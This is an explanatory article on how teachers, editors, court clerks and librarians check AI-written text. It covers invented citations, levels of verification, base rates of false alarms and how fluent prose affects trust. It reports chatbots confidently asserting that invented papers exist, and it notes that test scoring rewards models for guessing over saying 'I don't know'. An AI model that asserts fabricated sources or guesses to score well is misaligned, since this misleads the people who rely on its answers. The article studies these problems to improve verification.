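# How non-experts check AI-written text in schools, newsrooms, courts and libraries

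## What checking a text involves

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that sometimes presents made-up sources, quotations, people or facts as real. Researchers usually call this hallucination. Much of it reaches teachers, editors, court clerks and librarians, whose jobs include accepting or rejecting texts on subjects in which they have no special training. For these non-experts, checking can mean anything from glancing down a reference list to reading every source on it.

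*Librarian finds ‘preposterous number’ of fake references* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes a check by Jessica Waite, a librarian at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England. A psychologist at the hospital had asked for help finding two references cited in *From Surgery to Strength* (2025), an article on mental health after an ileostomy, a type of bowel surgery. Waite opened the journal issues where the two articles should have been and found different articles there. She then searched for the other references and found that 12 of the 14 on the list did not exist. *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, a Springer Nature journal, had published the article in May 2025, at least seven months before the publisher heard of the problem.

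The psychologist Marie Atallah, who wrote the article, told Retraction Watch that she had used AI among other tools, that each redraft had introduced invented sources, and that she had sent the journal the wrong version. She supplied a new list of 21 sources, and the site could verify four of them. All 25 sources in a third list appeared to be real.

### Who checks, and what they lack

Waite could do this without knowing about bowel surgery, but she needed access to the journals and time to look up fourteen items. Many verifiers have neither. Knowledge, access and time are separate needs. A teacher marking an essay outside their own field lacks subject knowledge, and an editor who meets a paywall lacks access to the source. A clerk with a stack of filings may have the knowledge and access but not the time.

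Subject knowledge can make a check almost effortless. Ben Williamson, who studies data in education and edits an academic journal, received a manuscript that cited a paper Williamson had never written. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) explains that an editor can instantly spot a false reference to their own work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, point out that authors who know less of the literature need more effort to recognise a source that does not exist.

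Experts can miss invented citations too. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examined 100 of them in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay suggests that reviewers miss such citations because they have limited time and spend it on a paper's methods and argument, not on checking that every cited work is real.

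### Why a model can cite nothing

A reference has a rigid form: surname, initial, year, title, journal, volume, pages. A language model learns which strings of words are likely from an enormous body of text, and a form that recurs so often is easy to learn. But no pattern predicts whether a particular person published a particular title on page 279, so models make errors about such facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimum rate for errors of this kind. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of its training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

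Later training could in principle teach the model to answer "I don't know". But most tests developers use give a point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", so models score better by guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year.

*GhostCite* (2026) describes how models guess at references by combining names, venues and technical terms common in a field into citations that look authentic but refer to no real work. Whether an answer contains citations depends on the prompt as well as the model. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports an audit of ten models in which none of 3,030 answers contained a formal citation unless the prompt had asked for one.

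### Authorship and truth

Whether an AI wrote a text and whether the text is true are different questions, but studies of checking often conflate them. People were inventing references long before chatbots. Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, describes a made-up reference that existed only to show authors the format the publisher Elsevier wanted. Nearly 400 journal articles and conference papers later cited it. Copying without reading probably explains much of this; Tay mentions a 2003 estimate that only about a fifth of people who cite a paper have read it.

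Atallah's drafts show that whether AI wrote a text and whether its references are real are separate questions. The second and third versions of the article have nearly identical prose, so a detector that scores prose for signs of AI should give both about the same result. Yet only four of the 21 references in the second version could be verified, while those in the third all appear to be real. *GhostCite* notes that detection tools of this sort mostly target the writing, not the accuracy of the citations.

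Who or what wrote a text is some evidence of whether it is true. On arXiv, a large archive of scientific preprints, Zhao and colleagues found more non-existent references in papers whose wording showed stronger signs of AI assistance. That is a reason to check such a paper more closely, but it does not establish whether any particular reference is real. A teacher who proves that a student used a chatbot still has to check the bibliography.

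### Four levels of a check

The reference that Williamson spotted lists B. Williamson as the author of a 2021 article, "Education governance and datafication", in the *European Educational Research Journal*, volume 20, issue 3, pages 279–296. Suppose a student essay cites this article, quotes a sentence from it, and relies on it for the claim that school data systems move decisions from teachers to officials. A checker can ask four questions about that passage, and answering each requires something the previous one did not.

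Checking that a source exists requires a catalogue or the journal's own table of contents, some time, and hardly any knowledge of education policy. The checker opens volume 20, issue 3, and looks for the article. Typing the title into a search engine is quicker but less reliable. When Williamson tried it, the same title turned up with a second author and a different journal. Tay found 43 citations to the two-author version on Google Scholar, which creates records for some references that it cannot match to any document. Information Matters describes how citations to a paper that was never written look like confirmation that it exists. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it answered that the paper existed and gave as evidence a web page that only cited it.

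Checking whether a cited source exists can be inconclusive. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) sorts references into existing, fabricated and unresolved, where unresolved references are those that nobody can reliably verify. A print-only book that no index covers may be unresolved, and so may a web page whose link has died. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) distinguishes such lost sources from ones that never existed. Showing that a source does not exist generally takes more work than finding one that does.

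To check that the author, title and place of publication match, the verifier needs the complete record of the real work and has to compare it with the reference field by field. Each part of the Williamson reference is believable alone, since Williamson is a real researcher who works on these topics and has published in that journal, but the combination is false. Other references pass the existence check and fail this one. The second list from Atallah (2026) placed a 2000 article by DiMatteo, Lepper and Croghan, on depression and patients' failure to follow treatment, in volume 284 of *JAMA*, while the third list placed it in volume 160 of the *Archives of Internal Medicine*. In one case from *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a survey of references in computing education research, the title and venue were right but every author was wrong.

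Mixtures like these are common. Ansari classified 66 of the 100 NeurIPS citations as entirely invented and 27 as blends of real and false details. Some had a working link to an unrelated paper, so a person who checks only that the link opens a paper can miss the error.

The match check also needs a rule for how much error to allow, because honest authors misspell names and get years wrong. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a citation as hallucinated if its author list matches no verified record, after allowing for ordinary variations in names. Zhao and colleagues test only whether the title exists, so a citation with a real title and invented authors would pass. Two careful audits of the same reference list could therefore report different numbers of fakes.

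To check whether a quotation is exact, the verifier needs the full text, not just a catalogue record. The text may require a subscription, but with a searchable copy the check is easy and takes little expertise. The verifier can reject the student's quotation from Williamson without seeing a full text, because the cited article does not exist.

Checking whether the source supports the claim is the most demanding of the four checks, because the verifier has to read the source and know enough to judge what follows from it. All of Atallah's drafts say that many patients describe their stoma, the surgical opening, as "a second chance at life". The second draft cites two quality-of-life studies for this, and the third adds a two-page nursing journal article with that phrase as its title. The phrase is now easy to find, but the verifier would still have to read the sources to learn whether "many"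 patients said it. The third draft also has a sentence about how psychological distress affects healing after an operation, which cites a 1997 paper whose title refers to surgical stress. The paper may well be relevant, but a hospital librarian could not be expected to judge that.

Atallah told Retraction Watch that only the references had changed and that "all claims remain unchanged". Replacing an invented source with a real one fixes the problem at the first two levels, but someone must still check the fourth from scratch for every sentence that has a new source. It is also easy to make the reverse mistake and assume that a claim is false because its reference is invented. The student may be right about school data systems, but the essay gives no reason to think so.

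Lawyers make similar distinctions. Legal scholar Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, separates fabricated authorities, false quotations and misrepresented authorities. For *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which New York lawyers had used ChatGPT for research, it lists ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented authorities. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* quotes a 2026 change to court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". That wording plainly covers whether an authority exists and whether the citation matches it, but it is less clear how far "accurately" also covers whether the authority supports the claim.

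### How often an alarm is right

Two numbers describe how well a person or a tool tells false items from true ones. The hit rate is the share of false items that the checker marks as false. The false alarm rate is the share of true items that the checker marks as false. A third number, the base rate, is the share of all items that are false, and it depends on the texts rather than the checker.

The person who receives an alarm wants to know something else, namely how likely the marked item is to be false. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

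*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose a checker has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and it examines 1,000 references from each of two piles.

| | 30% of items false | 1% of items false |
|---|---|---|
| False references | 300 | 10 |
| False references marked (hits) | 240 | 8 |
| True references | 700 | 990 |
| True references marked (false alarms) | 70 | 99 |
| All alarms | 310 | 107 |
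| Share of alarms that are right | about 77% | about 7.5% |

The checker is equally skilled in both columns. In the second, more than nine in ten of the references the checker flags are genuine, because there are so many genuine references to flag by mistake.

Published research looks like the second column. Zhao and colleagues estimate that by August 2025, between 0.21% and 1.91% of references were non-existent, depending on the archive, after subtracting the share that already went unmatched before chatbots. In the survey in *Testing Our Foundations*, this rarity meant that most of the checking effort went on references that were never confirmed as invented. Manual checking confirmed 30 of 464 suspect references as invented, about 6.5%. The checking was conservative, so a few of the others may also be fakes that nobody could prove.

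At the opposite extreme, 12 of the 14 references in Waite's list were false. The same imperfect checker would be right about 98% of the time when it flagged a reference there, and two missing articles were good grounds for suspecting the rest. Lists that bad are unusual. Zhao and colleagues found most of the growth in papers where a small share of the references matched nothing, so a verifier will more often look for one or two fakes among dozens of real sources.

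Chris Graf, who directs research integrity at Springer Nature, told Retraction Watch that simple detection tools can produce false positives, and that authors write references in many different ways, often without a DOI, the permanent code that identifies an article. False positives can outnumber correct alarms when few items are faulty. If 1% of items are faulty, a tool that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest is right in only 7.5% of its alarms. Raising the hit rate to 100% lifts that share to about 9%, while keeping the hit rate at 80% and cutting the false alarm rate to 1% lifts it to about 45%.

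## How fluent writing affects trust

A teacher or editor has usually read some of the text and formed an impression of it before looking up any references. Part of that impression comes from how easy the text was to read, which psychologists call processing fluency. They usually explain its effect on belief in two steps. A sentence that is easy to read feels familiar, as if the reader had come across the claim before. The reader then takes that feeling as a sign that the claim is true, because familiar claims have mostly turned out to be true in the past.

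### Repeated statements and coloured type

The first evidence came from studies of repetition. In 1977 the psychologists Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino found that people rate a statement as more likely to be true when they encounter it a second time. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues ran a later version with students at Heidelberg University, reported in *Fluency and positivity as possible causes of the truth effect* (2011). The students read 60 obscure statements, did another task for 15 minutes, and then judged 120 statements, half of which they had just seen. Eighteen of the students had no information about whether the first list was true. For emotionally neutral statements, repetition nearly doubled the share these students judged true, and whether the statements were true made almost no difference. They judged 75% of the repeated true statements and 72% of the repeated false ones to be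 true, compared with 38% of the new true statements and 39% of the new false ones.

Repetition makes a statement feel easier to process, but people may also remember the statement and treat that memory as support for it. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested the effect of ease without repetition. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", some in colours that were easy to read on a white screen (blue and red) and some in colours that were harder to read (green, yellow and light blue). The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones true more often than chance.

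The effect of colour contrast on judgments of truth is small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with about 0.49 for repetition across 70 studies. It may also be unreliable. In the two online studies in *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them any truer. An analysis that pooled these studies with earlier ones suggests that the effect is less robust than psychologists had thought, so it is a weak basis for a theory of trust in chatbots.

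*Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) proposes that people learn to use the ease of taking in a claim as evidence that it is true, because ease and truth tend to go together in everyday life. A plausible reason is that people repeat a true claim more often than any one of the false alternatives to it. Unkelbach and colleagues compare the feeling of ease to the sense of depth in a drawing. Two converging lines look like a road running into the distance even to a viewer who knows the paper is flat, but the viewer doesn't have to act on what they see.

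If people learned to associate ease with truth, they should be able to learn the opposite, and to some extent they can. Some of the Heidelberg students were told that everything in the first list was false, and they judged fewer than 20% of the repeated neutral statements to be true. That may be partly recognition, since a student who remembered a statement could apply what they had been told. The experiments in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (2015) trained people to associate ease with falsehood. The training worked better when the ease came from colour contrast than from repetition, and what people learned from contrast did not carry over to repetition. A reader might likewise learn to distrust a chatbot's stock phrases but still trust text that is easy to read for other reasons.

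### Why polish used to carry information

A text can also impress people by being hard to read. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. People found explanations with jargon harder to understand but more satisfying, because they assumed that the jargon filled gaps in the explanation. Asking people to produce their own explanation first reduced the effect. A reference list may have a similar effect by suggesting that support exists somewhere the reader hasn't looked, although these experiments did not test that.

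Economists have another explanation for why polished writing impresses people, which does not depend on how easy it is to read. A signal is informative about a quality when people who lack that quality find the signal harder to produce, an idea that goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets. Suppose a good programmer and a weak one apply for the same job. The good one quickly sees what the job needs and writes a specific proposal in ten minutes. The weak one would need an hour to write anything as specific, so he decides it isn't worth the effort and sends a generic paragraph. The employer never sees the effort but can learn that specific proposals tend to come from good programmers. If both programmers have a chatbot, both send specific proposals, and the employer can no longer use the proposals to tell them apart.

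Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers submit a short written proposal and a price. Before chatbots were common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26, on a site where prices ran from $30 to $250. Workers who sent more tailored proposals tended to have spent more time on them, and that time predicted whether they would complete the job. After chatbots spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker they hired would finish. Among proposals that workers wrote with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

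Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case calculated from data that predate chatbots, not a measurement of what happened afterwards. Employers had little else to judge ability by, since what they could see of a worker apart from the proposal and the price, such as reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

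All of this concerns whether a person can do a job, but a teacher or an editor wants to know whether sentences are true. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) connects the two by arguing that articulate prose used to require education and editing, so it was imperfect evidence that the writer was competent. Someone who could write a smooth article on recovery from bowel surgery, with a page of correctly formatted references, had probably read some of the literature. It was always possible to write beautifully and be wrong, but that used to take work and now takes none. A reader who judged Atallah's second and third drafts by their writing would trust them equally, despite the difference in their references.

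In the largest experiment on AI-assisted writing, AI help narrowed the differences in how confident writers seemed. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs of political opinion and then to edit an AI-written version until it reflected their view. Another 10,017 people, who were told nothing about AI, rated the paragraphs on 100-point scales. They rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative, and the writers 7.8 points more confident. They also thought the writers were better educated. Apparent confidence rose by about 18 points for writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unconfident (the tenth percentile) but by under three points for those at the ninetieth percentile, so it was harder for readers to tell which writers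 were sure of themselves.

### What readers believe

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether readers can tell fluent fabrications from fluent true text. They recruited 81 people online, excluding anyone who claimed expertise in the topics, and had each of them rate three short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The fabrications, which featured a fictional "Hua Dynasty" and an invented molecule called "Theanine-B", matched the true summaries in length and tone. When the text had no label, the fabrications averaged 6.28 and the true text 5.78. If readers rated both kinds alike, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 43% of the time (*p* = .43).

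It is tempting to conclude that readers cannot tell the difference at all, but the result is weaker than that. A gap of half a point with *p* = .43 implies a margin of error of roughly 1.2 points either way, so the true gap could be anything from about 1.7 points in favour of the fabrications to 0.7 in favour of the truth. The design adds a further problem, because the groups read different topics:

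| | No label | "Made with AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Silk, fabricated | Matcha, true |
| Group 2 | Quantum computing, true | Silk, true |
| Group 3 | Matcha, fabricated | Quantum computing, fabricated |

Without a label, every fabrication was about silk or matcha, and the only true text was about quantum computing. Perhaps people are less willing to vouch for a paragraph on quantum computing. The labelled texts had the reverse pairing, and readers gave the true ones an average of 6.70 and the fabricated one 5.04. If topic, truth and label each add or subtract a fixed amount, the four averages imply that readers rated true text 0.58 points above fabricated text, and silk and matcha 1.08 points above quantum computing. This estimate is rough because the data are noisy, and the label may have made people read more carefully, which would make the estimate invalid. But it is compatible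 with readers having a slight ability to tell true from false.

The experiment also doesn't show that fluency caused the errors, since every text was fluent. A reader who has never heard of the Hua Dynasty would probably judge a clumsy paragraph about it no more accurately. Some participants did report relying on style, and one judged accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed". A study would have to vary the style of the texts to measure how much it matters.

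Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in AI models' answers. Their 301 participants saw questions with an AI model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. In the second experiment, the explanation was long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words), or just a statement of how sure the model was.

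Long explanations did not make people better at picking out the correct answers. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with a score called AUC, the chance that a person puts more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers scored between about 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained information about which answers were correct that the explanations did not convey. The phrase "I am not sure" did lower people's confidence, and "I am sure" raised it.

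These numbers call for caution because the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, and the researchers chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. A current model would give fewer wrong answers, so high confidence in them would be less misplaced. Its explanations may also be better evidence of whether an answer is right. Still, this is among the clearest cases in the literature of extra text making people believe answers more without helping them judge which are right.

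Röttger and colleagues gave 802 readers 20p each and let them pass any part of it to the writer of a paragraph, who would receive three times that amount and could return some. Readers passed on about 1.6p more to AI-assisted writers. The difference was 0.6p when the AI had barely changed how the writer came across and 2.5p when it had changed that a lot. This is only indirect evidence about factual trust, because trusting somebody to return money isn't the same as believing what they write, and the AI-assisted paragraphs may have been better argued. The result still fits the signalling account well, since readers seem to have treated the writing as evidence about the person.

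### What readers check

Believing a text is different from failing to check it. Waite could have found the article on ileostomies convincing and still searched for every reference because the job required it. A clerk may doubt a filing but let it through for lack of time. The experiments on belief do not show whether readers would check a text, and Steyvers and colleagues told the participants who answered trivia questions not to look anything up.

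Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) comes closer to showing how people check AI output in practice. ("Fluency" in the title means skill with AI, not ease of reading.) Anthropic used its own models to look for 11 kinds of behaviour in 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced what the company calls an artifact, such as a document, code or an app. Users checked facts 3.7 percentage points less often in those conversations than in the others. They were also 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

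One explanation is that people stop asking questions when work looks finished. Anthropic suggests this but also gives two other plausible explanations. Someone who asks for a web page has fewer facts to check than someone who asks about a medicine. People may also check elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague, which wouldn't appear in the conversation. The data are correlational, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. The drop is also not large, at about four fewer conversations with a visible fact-check in every hundred, though that could be a sizable share of such checks if they are rare to begin with.

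Lack of interest alone seems unlikely to explain why users who were making artifacts questioned Claude's reasoning less, because they put more work into the conversation in other ways. They were 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goal and 9.7 points more likely to refine the result. In the sample as a whole, people who refined results were also much more likely to question Claude's reasoning, so one would expect more questioning in the artifact conversations. These users may have questioned less because they could test what they were building by using it. They also differ from a teacher or an editor, who receives a finished text from somebody else and never sees the conversation behind it.

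In *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems*, Atlassian, a company that sells workplace software, describes an experiment on whether polish itself reduces scrutiny. Its researchers asked 903 office workers to review either a rough or an AI-polished version of the same proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two deliberate flaws: it had no plan for getting employees to use the new help site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by fewer requests. Reviewers of the polished version were 22% less likely to notice the missing plan and 15% less likely to notice the bad measure. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback and 2.5 times as likely to regard the draft as highly finalised.

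Reviewers spent 62% more time on the polished version and read it 31% more slowly (it also seems to have been longer). The effect of polish looks much more like signalling, in which reviewers take a professional appearance as a sign that somebody has already done the work. If polish worked by making text easier to take in, the slower reading should have made reviewers more suspicious. Marking a version "Early Draft" and asking for feedback removed nearly all of the effect, which also suggests signalling, since the label didn't change how easy the prose was to read.

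Atlassian reports that managers and workers over 45 spotted the flaws about equally well in either version, while younger and entry-level staff did much worse with the polished one. This is encouraging for experienced editors, but the finding comes from Atlassian's own laboratory, and other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on it. The flaws were also gaps in a plan, which a reader can find by thinking. Alertness helps with an invented reference only if it leads the reader to search for the source.

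Other evidence on detecting errors is weaker. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators recognised fewer of the errors in chatbot answers that were more plausible and fluent, but the answers came from different chatbots and prompts, so the errors themselves may have been harder to spot. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who trusted an AI's reasoning more caught fewer of the errors in it. Trust may have made them careless, or people who missed an error may have had no reason to lower their trust. *Eclipsing Expertise* (Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury, 2026) describes a better test, in which experts see the same analysis with the same logical error, in either more eloquent or less eloquent wording. The abstract, presented at AMCIS, an information systems conference, lists expected contributions but no results.

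### Readers who know or suspect that AI wrote it

There is also plenty of evidence that people trust AI text too little. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues asked people to compare human and AI versions of rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive texts. People could not tell the versions apart without labels, but when labels were added they preferred whichever version was labeled "Human Generated", by a score of more than 30%. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Altay and Gilardi in which AI labels made news headlines seem less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them.

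It is less clear how large this penalty is for truth in particular. By the rough calculation above, the label's effect in Zhang and colleagues' own experiment was less than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. Readers also mark text down for some reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), many readers who learned that AI had helped with a text questioned the author's expertise, but others complained that the writing no longer felt heartfelt. Researchers at Michigan Ross, a business school, found that people enjoyed identical stories less when they believed AI was involved, and that nothing the researchers tried reliably removed this reaction. An editor who dislikes a news feature for this reason may still not know whether its sources exist.

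The penalty also depends on readers knowing that AI wrote the text. University of Michigan's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive…* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 Americans read AI-written messages, such as an apology by email. Those who knew that AI had written them called the sender lazy or insincere. Those who were told nothing about who wrote the message, as is usual in ordinary life, rated the sender as favourably as people who believed a human had written it, according to PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*. People who were told that AI might be involved were also much closer to the favourable view. Students who submit AI-written essays do not usually label them, so their teachers will mostly be in the same position as the uninformed group.

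Some readers suspect AI writing even without a label. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, studied 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books and found that 4.4% voiced suspicion that AI had written the book. For books about generative AI the figure was 35.1%, though that is only 13 of 37 reviews. Some of these reviewers used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or formulaic prose. Others had evidence that they could notice without judging the style, such as pasted chatbot responses or an author who did not seem to exist. In the field experiments of *Labor market signals* (2026), recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI put more value on high-quality letters that people had written themselves.

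Unkelbach's account predicts this kind of learning, but it is of limited use for checking because most people, even specialists, find a chatbot's style hard to recognise. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues asked 69 readers with a background in machine learning to judge research abstracts. The readers were confident in their guesses but could not reliably identify which abstracts AI had written or edited, and they gave the highest ratings to human abstracts that AI had edited. Dibia cites other work in which people who write with chatbots every day recognised AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy, so practice may help.

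A reader who can recognize AI-written text still can't tell from that alone whether it is accurate, because honest writers often use AI to polish accurate work. A teacher who starts to distrust every smooth essay will doubt more of the fabricated ones, but also more of the sound ones. Where fabrications are rare, most of the extra doubt falls on students who made nothing up.

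## When people decide to check

Most people who use chatbots say they check the output at least some of the time. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025). Of the 187 who used chatbots, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% verify it selectively and 11% never do.

Several people who said they verified everything also admitted relying on AI summaries without checking them. The sample probably leans towards careful users, since Ryser and colleagues recruited through their own university, LinkedIn and email, and 82% of the users already knew that chatbots make things up. They cite two larger surveys that found less checking. KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it, and EY found that fewer than a third of users checked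 regularly.

The highest figure comes from a small medical survey in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), in which 85% of respondents said they cross-check AI answers against external sources. But they were describing how they deal with hallucinations, so some may have meant that they check only answers that already look wrong.

### What people do when someone is counting

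In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates ask nine chatbots questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and judge whether the answers were accurate. The instructions did not mention references, but the software recorded how often students hovered over or clicked on them. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students were still satisfied with the answers, mostly rating them above 4 out of 5.

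Twelve students is a very small sample, and a student who already knows why leaves change colour has little reason to open a source. Still, these students were explicitly told to judge accuracy, unlike ordinary users. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. When Google showed an AI Overview, its AI-written summary above the search results, people clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits. Most of these searches were probably about minor matters, so the figure is weak evidence of how a court clerk behaves at work.

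Counting clicks on references also misses a lot of checking. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The answer was wrong half the time. A browser extension recorded every page participants opened, and 82 consulted a source other than AI on all six questions, while 63 did so on none. Only about 1% of the non-AI pages participants visited were ones the chatbot had linked to, because people who wanted to check ran their own searches.

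| Study | People | Task | How often they checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryser and colleagues | 187 chatbot users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland | Describe their own habits | 38% always, 51% selectively, 11% never |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 undergraduates | Judge answers from nine chatbots | Hovering and clicking both under 25% on every chatbot |
| Chapekis and colleagues | 900 US adults | Everyday Google searches | Clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits |
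| Yazan and colleagues | 199 paid participants | Six quiz questions, chatbot wrong on half | 41% used non-AI sources every time, 32% never |

No study here compares what the same people say and do, so the table does not prove that people exaggerate. The 41% in the experiment is close to the 38% in the survey. If a further message to the same chatbot counts as checking, only 13% of the experiment's participants did nothing, which is close to the survey's 11%.

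The experiment probably shows more checking than usual. A "Web Search" button sat under each answer, and the participants knew about the browser extension. Yazan and colleagues also excluded some people who didn't check, namely those who copied the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes.

Yazan and colleagues found no detectable difference in how often people checked a chatbot's right and wrong answers. People checked more if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, and less if they trusted chatbots in general. The researchers measured trust after the quiz, though, so some people may have trusted chatbots less because of what they found when they checked.

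Visiting more non-AI pages did not make people more accurate either, in large part because of the study's design. The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflicted, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading answer in the search results. People who consulted a second AI did tend to be more accurate.

People may be less likely to check a chatbot's answer when it cites sources. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, interviewed 20 students as they used Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. The students said that anything with real consequences needed a fact-check, but in most cases they were satisfied just to see citations. One asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and assumed that a citation to a health service website was sound. When the interviewer asked what the site was about, it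 turned out to offer training, called "Sage and Thyme", in talking to people in distress. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people also wanted chatbots to give sources, but some admitted that clicking through felt like too much effort.

### Sixteen academics at work

Browsing logs don't show why somebody decided to check. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 11 doctoral students and 5 postdocs use chatbots for research tasks they had already planned. Ten of the 16 had worked on their topic for a year or less, so many were closer to non-experts than their jobs suggest. Each participant thought aloud while working for half an hour, then gave an interview. The researchers told them beforehand only that the study was about how people look for information, because participants who knew it was about verification would probably have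 checked more.

Researchers identified seven influences on the decision to check: the type of task, how important checking seemed, the effort and benefit of checking, how accurate the answer seemed, how relevant it seemed, trust in the chatbot, and the consistency of the conversation.

People searching for literature checked the suggested sources closely. Those looking for ideas varied in how closely they checked, and one skipped the sources because "It's the idea that counts". When the task was to summarise a paper, participants checked parts of the summary if they knew the paper and often accepted it unchecked if they didn't. Readers who don't know the paper have more need to check, because they are less likely to notice an error otherwise.

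Nearly all participants thought verification mattered more for research than for everyday questions, but six put it off until they used the information in their own writing. Visani Scozzi and colleagues remark that new researchers may never reach that point. Six participants also noticed inaccuracies but ignored them because they seemed unimportant. One saw that the chatbot had named the wrong version of an AI model and moved on, but checked where a paper's data came from because the task depended on it.

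Participants thought an answer was less accurate when it clashed with something they already knew. One person went back to the paper because the summary "doesn't use the language the authors used," and another became suspicious when the chatbot merged two items from a list. Neatly formatted references reassured some participants but alarmed others who had seen invented ones before.

Trust in the chatbot could also change within a few minutes. One participant, who had received inaccurate quotations in the past, looked up the second quotation in an answer. The participant found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph, accepted it, and did not check the first quotation or the next two. The quotation would have failed a strict check if the chatbot had presented it as continuous.

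Even a perfect match would have been weak evidence about the other quotations, and a poor reason to stop checking. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to be a good one that gets 1% of quotations wrong or a bad one that gets 25% wrong. Before any check, the chance that a given quotation is wrong is 13%. Finding one correct quotation lowers the chance that the next is wrong only to about 11%, because even the bad chatbot gets most quotations right. Finding one wrong quotation raises it to about 24%, which is a good reason to check all the others.

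Many answers looked relevant because they opened by restating the request and listed sources with suitable titles. Participants had to open a source to find out that it did not support the claim. Inconsistent answers led people to look for their own mistakes. One participant, who had asked for papers on storytelling and received papers on something else, went back through the conversation to see whether the mistake was in the prompt.

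### How their checks failed

Many participants asked the chatbot for its sources, but this was unreliable. One asked three times and got invented references in academic style, along with the same two links, which were only partly relevant. Looking up a reference in Google Scholar worked better because it did not depend on the chatbot. Some people then judged a source's respectability by its journal or its author's publication record, but neither shows whether the source supports the claim. One participant dismissed a paper mainly because the journal didn't sound highly ranked.

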